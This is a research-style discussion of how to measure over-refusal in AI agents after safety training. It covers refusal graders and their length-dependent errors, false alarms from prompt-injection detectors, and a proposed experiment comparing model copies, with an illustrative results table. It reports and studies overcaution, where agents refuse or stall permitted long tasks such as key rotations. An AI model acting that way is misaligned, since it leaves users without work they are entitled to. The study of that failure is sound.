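The simplest way to check each run for a refusal is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". On samples of OR-Bench answers, Cui and colleagues found that this method differed from GPT-4 grading by only 2.4 percentage points for one model and 1.2 for another. Phrase searching is less suitable for agents, which can stall or end the session without using any such phrase.

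A classifier that detects harmful content can't reliably measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that refusing a harmless request is safe content, so even a perfect classifier will label it "safe". In the paper's tests on fine-tuned models, LlamaGuard-3 usually found less over-refusal than a phrase search did.

Asif and colleagues compared simpler methods of grading agents with their full procedure, which includes human review of difficult cases. Grading only the final response missed 18% of over-refusals. Combining checks of the recorded actions and permissions with language-model judgments of the trajectory missed 4%. Because the full procedure supplied the labels, the comparison measures how closely the simpler methods agree with it rather than how accurate they are.

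Language models also seem to become worse judges as trajectories grow. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, gave three kinds of automated evaluator pairs of agent trajectories and asked which was better. All three did much worse on long trajectories. The trajectories had 2 to 64 turns and averaged 10.6, so judging a 150-step task may be harder still. People did better on the refusal cases. Two annotators compared 51 pairs about safety refusals and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

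Grading errors that vary with task length can create a false length effect or hide a real one. Suppose a grader detects 95% of refusals in short tasks and mislabels 1% of other runs as refusals. In long tasks, it detects only 80% of refusals and mislabels 5% of other runs. A model that refuses 5% of tasks at both lengths would appear to refuse 5.7% of short tasks and 8.75% of long ones.

Comparing refusal rates before and after training removes only part of this error. The same grader would measure the rise from 5% to 15% on long tasks as a rise from 8.75% to 16.25%, or 7.5 points, and the 2-point rise on short tasks as 1.9 points. The measured excess would be about 5.6 points instead of the true 8. The error could be larger if training changes the model's style. For example, the grader might mistake terser answers for refusals more often.

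Developers can reduce the problem by grading the parts separately. Software can check whether the new keys are in the vault. A judge can read the decisive step, the relevant permissions and the agent's response without reading all 120,000 tokens. People should also grade a random sample at every length, including runs that the automated grader passed, so developers can estimate the grader's errors and correct the rates.

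Published agreement figures can make a grader look better than it is. In *AgentBoundary*, human and automated scores for helpfulness were within one point of each other in 91.0% of comparisons. But the scale runs from 0 to 3 and the pass mark is 2, so a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure. The benchmark also excludes any run without a usable score from the judge. If that happened more often in long tasks, the remaining runs might not be typical, so a test by length should report how many runs were excluded at each length.

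### Benign tasks from real use

A model can pass a test because the test resembles its training data. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found this problem in prompt-injection detectors, a kind of input filter. One detector scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But it also flagged about a third of a set of benign prompts about security-related subjects, taken from public collections.

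Shire and Kim then trained detectors on more benign prompts that resembled attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts constructed in a similar way, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Neither adding more training examples of the same kind nor changing the score at which a detector raises an alarm closed the gap. They did not test whether training on benign prompts like the public ones would close it.

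The test uses single messages on deliberately difficult subjects rather than agent tasks, so its false alarm rate of a third is not the rate ordinary users would see. The finding is still a reason for caution with matched benign trajectories. If the same language model writes both the training examples and the test, the excess refusals may fall to zero on the test while agents continue to refuse long tasks from real engineers.

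A developer should therefore also test on long tasks from real use, with the users' consent and private details removed. These are needed to estimate how often users meet a needless refusal. They will produce fewer refusals than tasks written for the test, which are better for comparing two versions of a model. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts yield very few refusals, which is why they built prompts to provoke them.

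The choice of real tasks can also distort the comparison. If the developer keeps only tasks that the old model completed, that selection will put the old model's refusal rate close to zero, and any later model will look more cautious. The sample should include tasks that the old model abandoned and people then finished.

### Two copies of one model

A developer can use these measurements to show that refusals of long tasks rose after safety training, but would need the unpublished experiment outlined earlier to show that the missing benign examples caused the rise. The simplest version of that experiment uses two copies of one model.

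Both copies learn from the same hazardous trajectories. One also gets matched benign trajectories, and the other gets the same number of short benign examples. The developer then tests both copies, and the original model, on benign and hazardous tasks at every length. The table shows what the results might look like for the shortest and longest tasks.

| Model | Benign tasks refused, short | Benign tasks refused, long | Hazards missed, short | Hazards missed, long |
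|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Trained with short benign examples | 4% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Trained with matched benign examples | 4% | 7% | 10% | 13% |

Here, the excess is 8 points with short benign examples and zero with matched ones. The matched examples removed the length cue, and the model remained almost as good at catching hazards in long tasks. But with 600 hazardous tasks per group, the difference between 12% and 13% is uncertain by nearly 4 points either way, so the model could still have become moderately worse at catching hazards.

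If the copy with matched examples missed 30% of hazards in long tasks instead of 13%, much of the other copy's apparent success at catching hazards would have come from refusing long tasks in general. Matching would then have exposed a weakness in reading long contexts, and the developer would need to train that skill directly. If both copies refused 15% of long benign tasks, the cause would probably be something other than the lack of matched examples, such as the hazardous examples themselves.

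A third copy, trained on long benign tasks about unrelated subjects, would show how close the match has to be. If it did as well as the matched copy, developers could train on existing collections of ordinary agent work and avoid most of the expense of building matched trajectories. If it refused few ordinary long tasks but many permitted key rotations, it would have learned the narrower rule of refusing long tasks on sensitive subjects.

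Two training runs can also differ by chance, even on identical data. Training three or more copies of each kind of model from different random starting points would show how large those differences are, which adding more test tasks cannot do.
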